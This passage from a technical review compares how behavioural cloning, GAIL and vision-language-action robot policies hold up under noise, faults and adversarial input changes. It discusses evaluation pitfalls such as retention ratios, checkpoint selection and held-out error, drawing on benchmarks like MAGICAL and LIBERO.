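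The result contrasts with that of Chae and colleagues, whose policies became more robust when trained under varied gravity or mass. The kind of disturbance may explain the difference. Gravity stays the same throughout a rollout, so a policy can learn movements that work in several settings, but noise that changes randomly at every step has no pattern to learn. Whatever the explanation, evaluators can't assume that training under a disturbance improves robustness.

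Each new combination of $\delta$ and $\xi$ requires training new policies, while a new level of $\eta$ requires only more rollouts. With five levels per axis and five seeds, cloning needs 25 trained policies and GAIL needs 125. GAIL took two days per policy on the peg task, so training 125 would take 250 days of computing. It would take less computing to vary each disturbance alone and add a few combinations, especially those in which practice and deployment share the same disturbance.

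### Ratios that flatter weak policies

A retention ratio can favor a policy that performs poorly even in calm conditions. In the Square grid, policies trained on demonstrations with noise of 0.4 succeeded 31.3% of the time in the calmest deployment and 44.8% on average in the other four, a retention of 143%. Policies trained on demonstrations with noise of 0.2 retained 102%, although they had a higher success rate at every deployment level. The ratio is undefined for a policy that always fails, and a policy that succeeds in 2 of 100 trials by luck can easily retain 100%.

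The simplest way to prevent misreading of the ratio is to publish the success rates with it. Chen and colleagues report the undisturbed success rate, the disturbed one, the difference between them and the ratio. A buyer who wants a robot that works in a noisy factory should compare the disturbed rates first. The ratio is more useful for diagnosing failures, because it shows how much of a low disturbed rate comes from the disturbance.

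Retention ratios don't work when returns can be negative. In an early version of their study, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank measured an average return of −863 for GAIL on the HalfCheetah robot. If a disturbance lowered that return to −1,295, the retention ratio would be 150%, so a policy that got worse would appear to have improved. Even when all returns are positive, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the ratios, although it can leave the ranking of the policies unchanged.

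A common remedy is to rescale the score. The formula in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* is

$$\text{normalised score}=100\times\frac{\text{score}-\text{random score}}{\text{expert score}-\text{random score}},$$

so a policy that acts at random gets 0 and the expert gets 100. If a random policy on HalfCheetah scored −1,400, a figure invented for this example, and the demonstrations counted as the expert, GAIL's return of −863 would become about 25 and −1,295 would become about 5. The retention ratio would then be about 20%. Rescaling gives the ratio a meaningful zero, but it can't rescue a policy whose undisturbed score is close to that zero.

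### When the expert also does worse

When deployment noise lowers a policy's success rate, some of the drop may reflect a harder task rather than poor learning. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* also tested a simple task in which a moving point must reach a target without hitting an obstacle. As deployment noise rose from 0.01 to 0.04, success fell from 100% to 96% for the script that had given the demonstrations, and from 97.7% to 93.3% for a policy cloned from 1,000 of the script's least noisy demonstrations. As a share of the script's success rate, the policy's fell only from 97.7% to 97.2%.

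An evaluation should also run the expert at every level of deployment disturbance. Comparing the learner's score with the undisturbed score shows whether the robot is still good enough to use, and comparing it with the disturbed expert's score shows whether better imitation could help. The expert isn't always an upper limit, since a learner that practised under the changed physics can do better.

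Demonstrations need the same check, because pushes during recording may cause the expert to fail. If the expert's success rate drops from 100% to 60% as $\delta$ rises, the learner's training data contains both pushes and poor trajectories. Reporting the expert's success rate during collection at least shows this.

### Levels without a common scale

The invented table supports only comparisons between methods under the same disturbance. Method A has a training robustness of 0.55 and a test robustness of 0.85, but this doesn't show that A withstands deployment disturbances better than demonstration disturbances, because both scores depend on the disturbance levels chosen. Milder disturbances in the demonstrations or stronger ones in deployment would have reversed which score was higher.

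Noise levels can mislead because the same number can correspond to very different disturbances. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* used standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.0 for noise in the robot's commands but 0.001 to 0.01 for noise in the resulting state. On the Square task in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, a shift of 0.2 in the movement spread the robot's states about as widely as a shift of 0.02 in the script's commands.

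Two disturbances can spread the states equally but affect learning differently. In the obstacle task, the researchers either disturbed the movement and logged the script's intended action, or disturbed the script's action and logged the disturbed one. With ten demonstrations and the highest noise level, policies trained on the intended actions reached 100% success in the calmest deployment, while those trained on the disturbed actions reached 88%. So $\delta$ isn't a single adjustable quantity, and researchers need to report what they logged.

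One solution is to measure disturbances by their physical effect. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) built LIBERO-CTRL, a benchmark with six kinds of disturbance. Five have their own units, with severity levels set at 2, 4 and 8 units. The sixth, rewording the instruction, has no numerical scale. For motor faults, they replayed fixed sequences of commands and chose the unit so that the hand strayed from its path by about 10, 20 and 40 mm at the three levels. They based the unit for the robot's starting position on the spacing between the benchmark's standard starting positions. This method makes levels reproducible and makes "twice as strong" meaningful within one kind of disturbance, but it doesn't show that level 4 of poor lighting is as hard as level 4 of a faulty motor.

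Pushes could be measured in millimetres of displacement during both demonstrations and deployment. Wrong labels can't be measured this way because they don't move the robot while the expert is recording. An evaluation could instead use the disturbance levels that are common in practice, such as the share of mislabelled steps in a company's logs and the typical delay of its motors. The resulting comparison would be useful to that company but would apply only to it.

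### Choosing the checkpoint

Training produces a series of *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved at different stages, and researchers have to pick one. If they pick the one that does best in the disturbed tests, they have used the test results as training information. This choice also inflates the score, because the best result is partly due to chance. If ten checkpoints each succeed half the time and each is run 20 times, the highest measured success rate will be about 67% on average.

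The same problem arises with any setting tuned on disturbed rollouts, such as the strength of the opponent in *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*. A clean design fixes the selection rule before the test, such as taking the last checkpoint or the one that scores best in undisturbed rollouts, and then measures final scores on fresh rollouts. If a method needs disturbed rollouts for tuning, the methods compared with it should get the same number, and the final test should use different levels or kinds of disturbance from those used in tuning.

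The training schedule can affect results as much as the choice of checkpoint. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) trained a robot policy to play chess from 10,000 simulated demonstrations. After 165,000 updates, a policy trained at a constant learning rate succeeded 49% of the time, while one whose learning rate fell to zero over the last tenth of training succeeded 60% of the time. An 11-point difference between two methods could therefore come from stopping them at different stages of their schedules.

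### Why action error can't replace rollouts

On-expert error on held-out demonstrations can't replace rollouts in the grid, even though rollouts on a real robot are slow. The recordings contain the expert's states but none of the states or sensor readings that a deployment disturbance would produce, so the error is the same for every $\eta$.

Held-out scores are misleading when the held-out recordings come from the same faulty source as the demonstrations. A policy that has copied a systematic error in the demonstrations gets a perfect score, while one that has averaged out random errors gets a poor score because its actions differ from every noisy label.

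Error on held-out demonstrations can be a poor guide to real-world success even without deliberate disturbances. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a low-cost robot arm picking a green ball from between two red ones and dropping it in a basket. Cowling compared the policies' errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 real rollouts. Within each kind, more data lowered the error and raised the success rate. But among policies of one kind trained on the same demonstrations, the error didn't predict which would do better.

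Among the kinds of policy trained on 200 demonstrations, those with higher error in predicting actions tended to succeed more often, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success. A diffusion policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. Part of this comes from how error was measured, because it covered the next 24 steps for that policy and up to 100 for others, and actions further ahead are harder to predict.

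Most of the failures had a simpler cause, which was idle time in the original recordings before the operator began to move. In 96% of the diffusion policy's rollouts, the arm never left its resting position. In matched training runs, cutting the idle time raised success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. Held-out demonstrations could not have revealed the failure, because the operator always moved eventually.

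Two other policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, make a fairer comparison because Cowling scored both over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their action errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Counting only the rollouts in which the arm started moving, the rates were 71% and 73%. So the action error was informative about how the policies performed after the arm started moving. Cowling recommends reporting failures to start separately from success after starting.

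The study also shows that a supposedly undisturbed test can easily include a disturbance. The operators recorded the demonstrations at roughly 500 lux, but the rollouts took place at 117 to 394 lux, so these scores are not quite $J(0,0)$ in the notation of the grid. It is unclear how much the darker room contributed to the failures.

Random seeds made a large difference on the robot as well. Four SmolVLA policies, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds, started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten rollouts each, while their action errors differed by about 1%. An evaluator who uses only one seed per grid cell could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of $\delta$.

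The chess study found a similar gap during training. With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, but at that point the policy never succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the success rate had risen to 10%.

Early in training, the loss can be a good guide to a policy's success rate. *RoboDrop* (2026) measured both on two simulated tasks, Can and Lift, over roughly the first pass and a half through the data. On Can, the loss fell from 2.16 to 0.62 while success rose from 0% to 43%, and on Lift it fell from 1.22 to 0.61 while success rose from 0% to 91%. Held-out error can therefore show that a policy is learning, or that training has broken, before anyone spends time on rollouts.

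### MAGICAL

The MAGICAL benchmark covers the top row of the grid, keeping the demonstrations the same and varying the deployment. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) introduced it because researchers usually tested imitators in the same setting that had produced the demonstrations, where a policy can score well by memorising a sequence of movements.

MAGICAL has eight tasks in a two-dimensional world, where a small robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around. All the human demonstrations of a task begin from one fixed arrangement. The tests change one aspect at a time. "Jitter" moves the robot and objects by up to 5% of the possible range, "Layout" places them at random, and "Colour" and "Shape" change the blocks. Other tests vary the number of blocks or slightly alter friction and motor strength, and a final test combines all the changes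 that apply to the task. A robot that does nothing scores 0, and a perfect demonstrator scores 1.

Toyer and colleagues trained cloning and GAIL on ten demonstrations per task, with five seeds each. The table gives average scores over all tasks.

| Method | As demonstrated | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

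Cloning retains 63% of its score and GAIL 62%, averaged over the four changes, but GAIL retains more when objects move and cloning retains more when colours change. One figure for test robustness isn't enough because it can hide differences like this. The published averages pool easy and hard tasks, so their spread is too wide to test whether this difference is reliable.

Testing one change at a time also helped to identify what the policies had learned. On a task where the robot had to push out the one block whose colour didn't match its surroundings, policies drove along a similar forward arc wherever they started. *Data augmentation* randomly shifts, rotates and recolours the images during training. Under Jitter, cloning's score fell from 0.55 to 0.37 without augmentation, but only from 0.64 to 0.56 with it. Almost all of the benefit came from the shifts and rotations.

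Some of MAGICAL's tests go beyond what engineers usually call disturbances. A new layout can require a completely different path, so a policy that recovers well from a push may still fail because it hasn't learned the task. The benchmark also uses clean demonstrations, so it can't measure robustness to disturbances in training.

### Paired runs

Newer benchmarks pair disturbed rollouts with undisturbed ones. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues run each policy without disturbance on 40 tasks, using five random seeds per task. They then repeat every combination of task and seed under each of 22 disturbances at three strengths, applying one disturbance at a time and keeping the goal and success test the same. Each policy has 200 undisturbed and 13,200 disturbed rollouts.

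Pairing each disturbed rollout with an undisturbed one from the same starting position ensures that neither condition gets easier starts. Suppose a policy succeeds in 160 of 200 undisturbed rollouts and 140 of 200 disturbed ones, a drop of 10 points. With unrelated starting positions, the standard error of the drop would be 4.3 points. With paired positions, it would be 2.3 points if the disturbance turned 22 successes into failures and 2 failures into successes. Both calculations treat the rollouts as independent, which underestimates the error when many come from the same task. Sawada and Kasahara therefore calculate their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks.

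An overall retention ratio also depends on the mix of disturbances. Ten of LIBERO-MOR's 22 disturbances affect the camera image and two affect the scene, so the average gives image disturbances five times as much weight as scene disturbances. A user whose cameras are reliable but whose objects move around would need an average with different weights.

Using the same starting configurations for every test can also show changes that overall success rates hide. Sawada and Kasahara applied six disturbances separately and then all together, from the same 400 starting configurations. At medium strength, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded under every disturbance alone but failed under the combination in 13.5% of configurations. In another 13.75%, it failed under at least one disturbance alone but succeeded under the combination. The share of configurations in which it passed all six separate tests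 was therefore within 0.25 percentage points of the share in which it passed the combined test, although the outcome differed in 27.25% of configurations.

For policies that choose their actions partly at random, changes in outcome may just be luck. Sawada and Kasahara repeated their tests with three random policies and found similar rates of change, which they take as evidence against this explanation. But a policy that succeeded or failed purely by chance would also show similar rates each time. A stronger check would repeat the same condition from the same configurations and count how many outcomes differ. Only changes beyond that number would be due to the disturbances.

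Researchers could pair the demonstrations in the same way. To simulate a faulty log, they can corrupt a copy of the recordings, so that the clean and disturbed datasets contain the same trajectories. Pushes need new recordings, because each push changes everything the expert does afterwards, but the expert can at least start from the same positions. Both LIBERO benchmarks test publicly released policies that were already trained, so they vary only the deployment conditions. To fill in the other rows of the grid, someone would have to retrain each of these large models on disturbed demonstrations.

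## What do direct comparisons of cloning and adversarial imitation show?

Most studies that compare cloning and adversarial imitation cover only a few cells of such a grid. Much of the apparent contradiction between their results comes from differences in where the disturbance entered and whether the adversarial learner practised at all.

### Peg insertion with noise everywhere

GAIL did best in the peg experiment by Drolet and colleagues. They trained ten policies per method at each of three noise levels and standardised the scores, so that 0 is the average over all rollouts and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The expert scored 0.40 at every level.

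| Method | 50 demonstrations: no noise | Low | High | 200 demonstrations: no noise | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.36 | −1.06 | −2.43 | 0.43 | −0.05 | −0.55 |
| Implicit cloning | 0.39 | −1.58 | −3.14 | 0.40 | −1.35 | −2.46 |
| ACT | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Diffusion policy | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| GAIL | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

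Implicit cloning learns to score possible actions and takes the one with the best score. ACT (Action Chunking Transformer) and the diffusion policy are also cloning methods, but they receive the last four observations and execute four actions at a time.

With 200 demonstrations and no noise, plain cloning and GAIL score almost the same. Under high noise, cloning's score falls by about one standard deviation, while GAIL's hardly changes. But the high-noise runs had noise in the demonstrations, GAIL's training environment and the final test, so the scores don't show how much each contributed to the difference.

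The design also removed any benefit cloning might have gained from noise injection, because the log recorded the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones. Cloning's score under high noise rose from −2.43 to −0.55 as the number of demonstrations increased from 50 to 200. Random label errors averaging out could explain this rise, but so could the additional states covered by more data.

The chunking cloners did as well as GAIL, even though they learned from noisy demonstrations, ran under noise and had no practice. So the task was still learnable with bad data and a noisy test, and practice wasn't the only way to cope. Drolet and colleagues also found that adding chunks of observations and actions to plain cloning could improve it under noise. Part of the benefit may come from the observations, since averaging four independent readings halves their random error. The rest may come from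 committing to several actions, which in theory can limit compounding errors.

GAIL used 128,000 practice rollouts per policy, or 640 for each of the 200 demonstrations, and its result also depended on careful tuning. When the researchers varied the best settings by 15% in the environment without noise, GAIL's average score fell to −1.35, while cloning scored 0.35 and ACT 0.30. These scores are standardised separately, with the expert at 0.29. Longer training might have helped GAIL, but it had already reached the limit of two days per policy.

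The tuning also used the task reward, which the learners were not given. People who use imitation learning because they have no such reward would find it harder to choose GAIL's settings. Each policy's score was the best of ten evaluations during training, so it does not reflect any later decline.

The paper gives the range of the random scaling factors as 0.9 to 1.1 for the baseline, the "Zero Noise" environment. This is probably a mistake, and the range was meant for the low-noise environment. If it isn't a mistake, even the baseline was slightly disturbed.

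### Noise only in deployment

An older test comes closer to isolating the effect of practice. In *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models*, Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied demonstrations that mix several unlabelled behaviours, such as walking in six directions. Their cloning method, SOG-BC, gives the policy an extra input code that selects the behaviour. Training finds the code that best fits each recorded trajectory, then improves the policy for that code. SOG-GAIL adds GAIL's practice and reward to the same cloning loss, which is weighted by $\lambda_S$.

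Without disturbances, SOG-BC had a higher average return than SOG-GAIL on six of seven tasks. On Humanoid, SOG-BC scored 5,996, compared with 5,458 for SOG-GAIL and 6,207 for the expert. The exception was a HalfCheetah task with forward and backward running, where SOG-BC scored 222 and SOG-GAIL scored 1,533.

The researchers then replaced the policy's action with a random one 20% of the time, in deployment only. Without the random actions, a higher cloning weight had improved scores on every task except HalfCheetah. With them, higher weights worsened performance on several tasks. In a second test, the researchers switched the direction code of a simulated four-legged robot as it walked. Each demonstration kept to one direction, so the turns were new to the policies. The cloned policy often toppled over on sharp turns, while SOG-GAIL was able to switch between all six directions.

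These tests support the idea that practice teaches recoveries, because the demonstrations were the same and only the balance between the two losses changed. They are weaker evidence of how large the benefit is, because the random-action results appear only as curves, the reversal occurred on several tasks but not all, and the researchers reported the best training iteration for each method.

GAIL's practice in the environment during training doesn't protect it from every disturbance in deployment. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* trained policies with cloning and GAIL without motor noise, then added random noise to the finished policies' commands. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

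| Robot (expert's return) | Method | No noise | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (3,570) | Cloning | 127 | 114 | 117 | 179 |
| Hopper | GAIL | 3,506 | 2,572 | 1,360 | 598 |
| HalfCheetah (9,892) | Cloning | −359 | −375 | −355 | −409 |
| HalfCheetah | GAIL | 4,059 | 3,722 | 2,960 | 1,134 |
| Walker2d (4,585) | Cloning | 153 | 152 | 144 | 55 |
| Walker2d | GAIL | 3,847 | 3,603 | 2,626 | 608 |

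Cloning keeps 92% of its return on Hopper at noise 0.2, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the cloned policy could barely move even without noise. GAIL performs better at every noise level in the table, but on Hopper it loses more than half its return at a noise level it was not trained with.

The same study also trained GAIL on noisy demonstrations, which allows a comparison, for GAIL only, of clean and noisy demonstrations with and without motor noise. On HalfCheetah, noisy demonstrations lowered the undisturbed return from 4,059 to 3,481 and the return at motor noise 0.2 from 2,960 to 2,806. On Hopper, both returns rose by about 90 points. The runs varied by much more than this, so the results don't clearly show that noisy demonstrations made GAIL more robust to motor noise.

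### The dispute over subsampled demonstrations

A small training set may explain why cloning failed so completely even without disturbances. Following Ho and Ermon, *Imitating, Fast and Slow* kept only one step in 20 from each of four expert trajectories, which left the cloner with 200 state-action pairs.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking ValueDice* that this subsampling accounts for much of cloning's bad reputation on simulated locomotion tasks. These tasks have almost deterministic physics and always begin in nearly the same position, so a policy cloned from one complete trajectory could follow it without meeting an unfamiliar state. Subsampling removes most of the trajectory's states, and the policy has to guess how to act between those that remain.

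The theory supports this for problems with finitely many states and actions. Let $|S|$ be the number of states, $H$ the horizon and $m$ the number of complete trajectories. The upper bounds on cloning's loss of return are then, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{|S|H^2}{m}\;\text{ with random physics}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|S|H}{m}\;\text{ with deterministic physics.}$$

For a horizon of 1,000, the second bound is a thousand times smaller. With deterministic physics, the only risk is a starting state that no demonstration contains. From any other starting state, the policy can repeat the recorded actions and will reach the recorded states.

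In experiments with one complete trajectory, Li and colleagues found that cloning performed well early in training and then got worse as it overfitted. A small penalty on large network weights, called weight decay, prevented much of this decline and brought cloning close to the expert's performance. The cloner in earlier comparisons had also used the same hidden layers to learn how random its actions should be. This probably hurt its results, since Li and colleagues found that it lowered performance.

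Practice can fill these gaps, but not for every adversarial method. With ten trajectories subsampled in this way, DAC, a more sample-efficient relative of GAIL, still worked, but ValueDice, another adversarial method, failed even though it also allows practice. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to ValueDice's optimisation procedure, which lacks a stabilising technique that DAC uses.

Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank consider the subsampled test unrealistic, but Li and colleagues describe incomplete trajectories as common in practice. Both can be right, because throwing away recorded steps is artificial, but the same kind of gap occurs when a system logs one reading per second while its controller acts 20 times per second.

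The experiments also don't separate the effect of the gaps from the effect of the amount of data. If a full run lasts 1,000 steps, one complete trajectory contains five times as many pairs as the four subsampled ones. A cleaner test would compare one complete trajectory with 20 subsampled ones, so that both cloners train on 1,000 pairs.

GAIL keeps some of its advantage over cloning even with more expert data. In the published version of their study, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank gave every algorithm the same tuning budget and varied the number of expert trajectories. GAIL with later improvements did well at every data size, while cloning was a strong competitor when there was more data. In the early version of the study, GAIL's average return on HalfCheetah was negative, which suggests that the comparison can depend heavily on the implementation.

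The result with complete trajectories doesn't show that the cloner would recover from a disturbance in deployment. A policy that can repeat one recorded path does well when nothing pushes it off that path, and these tests applied no disturbances. Li and colleagues recommend tasks with random physics and more varied starting positions. The result does support Ma's view that earlier comparisons could make cloning look worse than it is, if Ma was referring to subsampling.

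### A discriminator without practice

The same paper explains why adding a discriminator to offline training need not make a policy more robust. If the learner has only recordings, every state comes from the expert, and the policy supplies only an action for it. The ideal GAIL objective then becomes

$$D_{\text{JS}}\big(d_E\,\pi,\;d_E\,\pi_E\big)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E}\Big[D_{\text{JS}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

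apart from constants. The right-hand side compares actions on the expert's states, so it is another cloning loss, and the discriminator can't penalise the policy for drifting into other states.

Li and colleagues prove a related result for a different measure of distance. With one expert trajectory, a finite horizon and finitely many states and actions, the policy that best matches the expert's occupancy offline is exactly the one cloning finds. They expect the same of other adversarial methods but have not proved it. Their experiments with ValueDice, whose inventors had reported that it beat cloning offline, fit that expectation. ValueDice used a penalty on its network weights and performed poorly without it. When cloning also had a weight penalty, the two performed about equally well.

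*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares three such offline learners under attack. The models learned from recordings of road intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, without any practice. Each received 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and up to ten nearby road users, and predicted the car's path over the next 20 steps. Two were cloners, one a simple network and the other a transformer. The third had the same design as the simple cloner, but its training loss added a discriminator's score to the cloning loss.

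The attacks changed the inputs after training. "Adversarial" here means that the changes are chosen to cause the largest error, and does not refer to a discriminator. One attack took a single step in the direction that increased the prediction error, and the other took ten smaller steps. Each of the 97 input numbers could change by at most 0.05. The table gives the error in metres at the end of the predicted path, averaged here over the study's three intersections.

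| Model | Undisturbed | One-step attack | Ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cloner | 0.05 | 1.91 | 6.39 |
| Transformer cloner | 0.06 | 1.91 | 6.32 |
| GAIL-style learner | 0.05 | 2.26 | 6.36 |

The averages give little support to Mohan and colleagues' conclusion that the models differ markedly in robustness. Under the stronger attack, the models' average errors are within 7 centimetres of one another. The differences are larger at single intersections, but the models' ranking changes from one intersection to the next. The transformer had the largest error at the first intersection and the smallest at the second. The results better support the conclusion that all three models were accurate without disturbances and vulnerable to the attacks.

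The limit of 0.05 also allows much larger disturbances to some inputs than to others. It allows a position in metres to change by only 5 cm, but if lane curvature is measured per metre, it can turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Random sensor errors would usually do much less damage than these attacks. If a prediction depended equally on all 97 inputs, a worst-case attack could push them all in the harmful direction, while random errors of the same size would mostly cancel and typically have about a tenth of the effect.

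Finally, the models made their predictions in a moving test car but didn't steer it. The study therefore measured errors in the proposed path but not recovery from them. Recovery is GAIL's main strength, and this setup couldn't have measured it even if the GAIL policy had practised.

### Playing against an opponent

A policy can also face disturbances from another player. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) uses Klask, a board game in which two players move magnetic pegs from beneath the board and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. The platform has a physical robot and a simulator. A policy chooses a peg's velocity 50 times a second, and the opponent and collisions can put the policy in positions that its own actions would not have led to.

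The researchers cloned a trained expert using four amounts of data, from 80,000 to 5 million simulated steps, and trained five policies on each. As the data increased, the share of variation in the expert's actions that the policies could predict on held-out expert states rose from 0.44 to 0.67. However, their results in play did not detectably improve. All four groups stayed about 0.015 goals per episode (one goal in 67 episodes) behind the expert, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

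Sohm and colleagues attribute the plateau to covariate shift. A cloner trained on human play gave some support for this, since its peg tended to end up against the walls, where human players rarely went. On the physical robot, the cloner trained on 5 million steps engaged the ball 31% less often than the expert. The 90th percentile of its time to return after losing contact was also longer, at 5.6 seconds compared with 3.4 for the expert. The two policies each played one session against the same person, for 7.3 minutes in total.

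The experiment doesn't rule out causes other than covariate shift. Sohm and colleagues caution that they have not isolated the opponent's contribution, and they tested the plateau with only one network design, which had two layers of 64 units. They also report setting the velocity readings to zero when training the cloners, because in the human data those readings almost reveal the recorded action. But without the ball's velocity, a cloner lacks important information that more demonstrations wouldn't supply. It would be useful to test a larger network with access to the ball's velocity before attributing the whole gap to covariate shift.

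GAIL trained for about 5 million steps and learned to play passively near the centre. The researchers tested what its discriminator had learned by changing only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator consistently rated positions closer to the ball as more expert-like, but its estimated probability of expert behaviour rose only from 0.50 to 0.52. Under the original GAIL reward, the policy would receive about 0.74 per step beside the ball and 0.69 far from it. Such a small difference can still guide learning, but random variation in the rewards can easily mask it.

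The action limits make this result hard to interpret. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second in each direction, while GAIL could use up to 1.0 and was at that limit on 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues warn that the discriminator may have told the two apart by speed instead of by quality of play. But the discriminator was only 55% to 60% accurate, and checking speed alone should have identified GAIL's commands almost every time. That points to a problem in this training set-up, and the researchers don't present the result as a general limitation of GAIL.

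When GAIL and a cloner trained on the human data played each other in simulation, GAIL apparently scored about 1.36 goals for every goal the cloner scored. But GAIL had the advantage of much faster commands, and the comparison used only one trained policy of each kind, so the result is weak evidence about which method handles an opponent better.

### Where the comparisons agree

In these comparisons, accuracy without disturbances was consistently a poor predictor of robustness. Cloning and GAIL performed almost equally on the peg task without disturbances but very differently under noise. SOG-BC usually beat SOG-GAIL until the random actions began, and the driving models' errors grew from centimetres to metres.

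These comparisons also fit the view that adversarial imitation owes its robustness to practice and not to the discriminator alone. GAIL and SOG-GAIL, which practised, coped better than a comparable single-step cloner, while the offline driving model did no better than the cloners. But practice isn't always necessary, since ACT and the diffusion policy matched GAIL on the peg task without it. Nor is it always sufficient, as the Klask experiment shows.

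GAIL's robustness also seems to depend on whether it was trained with the noise. It kept its score on the peg task under noise that was present in training, but lost 61% of its return on Hopper under noise that was not. The tasks and types of noise are too different for a direct comparison. A better test would train one GAIL policy with noise and another without it on the same robot. None of these experiments compared cloning and GAIL when only the demonstrations were disturbed, so GAIL's advantage in them is not evidence that it copes better with bad data.

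## How do today's large robot policies hold up under deployment disturbances?

Most of the policies compared so far were small networks trained for a single task. Many newer robots run *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which can perform many tasks by following written instructions. To build a VLA, developers usually take a network that already relates images to text and train it on large collections of robot demonstrations, mainly by behavioural cloning.

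VLAs usually execute actions in chunks. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, receives the instruction, the arm's reported position, and images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. It then outputs eight small movements, which the robot normally carries out before the model receives new images.

Three benchmarks from autumn 2026 test vision-language-action models (VLAs) under disturbances in LIBERO, a simulator with 40 household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Without disturbances, the best VLAs complete well over 90% of these tasks.

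### Twenty-two disturbances, one at a time

For LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues tested seven released models under 22 disturbances at three strengths, in 93,800 rollouts. The table gives success rates, with those in the third column averaged over all disturbances and strengths. The last column is the retention ratio.

| Model | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
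| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

Without disturbances, AVA-VLA beat CogACT by one percentage point, or two rollouts out of 200, but CogACT led by almost nine points when disturbances were added. About three of those points come from a single disturbance, which adds distracting clauses to the instruction. Under that disturbance, AVA-VLA succeeded in about 1% of rollouts, while CogACT kept at least 60% of its undisturbed success rate. The ranking otherwise hardly changed, with π0.5 first and UniVLA last with or without disturbances.

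Late commands did more harm than lost ones for every model. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 64% of rollouts when a fifth of its commands were lost, but in 14.5% when every command arrived five steps late. A likely reason is that a lost command leaves the hand only slightly behind, and the next images show where it is, while a delay makes every movement respond to an outdated situation. The comparison depends on how severe each disturbance is, since OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59% of rollouts with a delay of one step.

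Some of the results are hard to explain. Compressing the camera images to JPEG quality 90, a change people can barely see, cut π0.5's success rate from 97% to 74.5%. Adding one unrelated object to the scene cut it to 75.5%, but adding five cut it only to 93%. Chen and colleagues don't explain either result. They also stopped every rollout after 220 steps, which may have ended some too early, since Sawada and Kasahara allow 520 for the longest tasks.

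Running the disturbance code with every strength set to zero would show whether the test procedure itself lowers success. Without that check, the differences between models are more trustworthy than the size of the overall drop.

### Faults in the hardware

Mild disturbances did much less harm in LIBERO-RIG, where Cui and colleagues tested nine models under 11 kinds of hardware change over 881,500 rollouts. For the eight models that ran all the tasks, average success fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the mildest of five levels (a 1 cm shift of the robot's base, for example). Average success fell to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. Moving the main camera did the most harm at the middle level, reducing success to 44.8%.

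The two benchmarks give different results for errors in the robot's reading of its hand position. Random errors of about 3 cm cut π0.5's success rate to 48% in LIBERO-MOR, while errors of about 5 cm left it at 97% in LIBERO-RIG. A further test by Cui and colleagues may explain the difference. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of rollouts when only the policy received readings with 2 cm errors, but in 47% when the low-level controller that moves the arm received them. The policy can also use camera images of the arm, but the controller relies on the reading. The noise in LIBERO-MOR may have reached the controller too, although the paper describes it as a change to the policy's input.

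Executing several actions without a new observation can greatly reduce a policy's success when the control rate changes. LIBERO's robot normally carries out 20 commands per second. At five per second, each command lasts longer and the arm completes more of the requested movement. In one example, the same eight commands moved the hand 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 10% of its undisturbed level when it chose new actions after every eight commands, but only to 80% when it did so after every two.

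Delay was the most harmful fault in Cui and colleagues' early tests. Commands that arrived 0.4 seconds late cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. They left delay out of the final benchmark because the software around the policy can fix it by waiting for the arm to stop before requesting new actions. That works in LIBERO, where objects stay still, but it wouldn't help a robot that has to take something from a moving hand.

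### Several disturbances at once

A robot can have a loose camera, poor lighting and a slow motor at the same time. The simplest way to predict its success rate in such a case is to multiply the success rates measured under each disturbance alone. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time under each of six disturbances, the predicted rate under all six is 74%. This prediction will be too low if the disturbances tend to cause failures from the same starting configurations.

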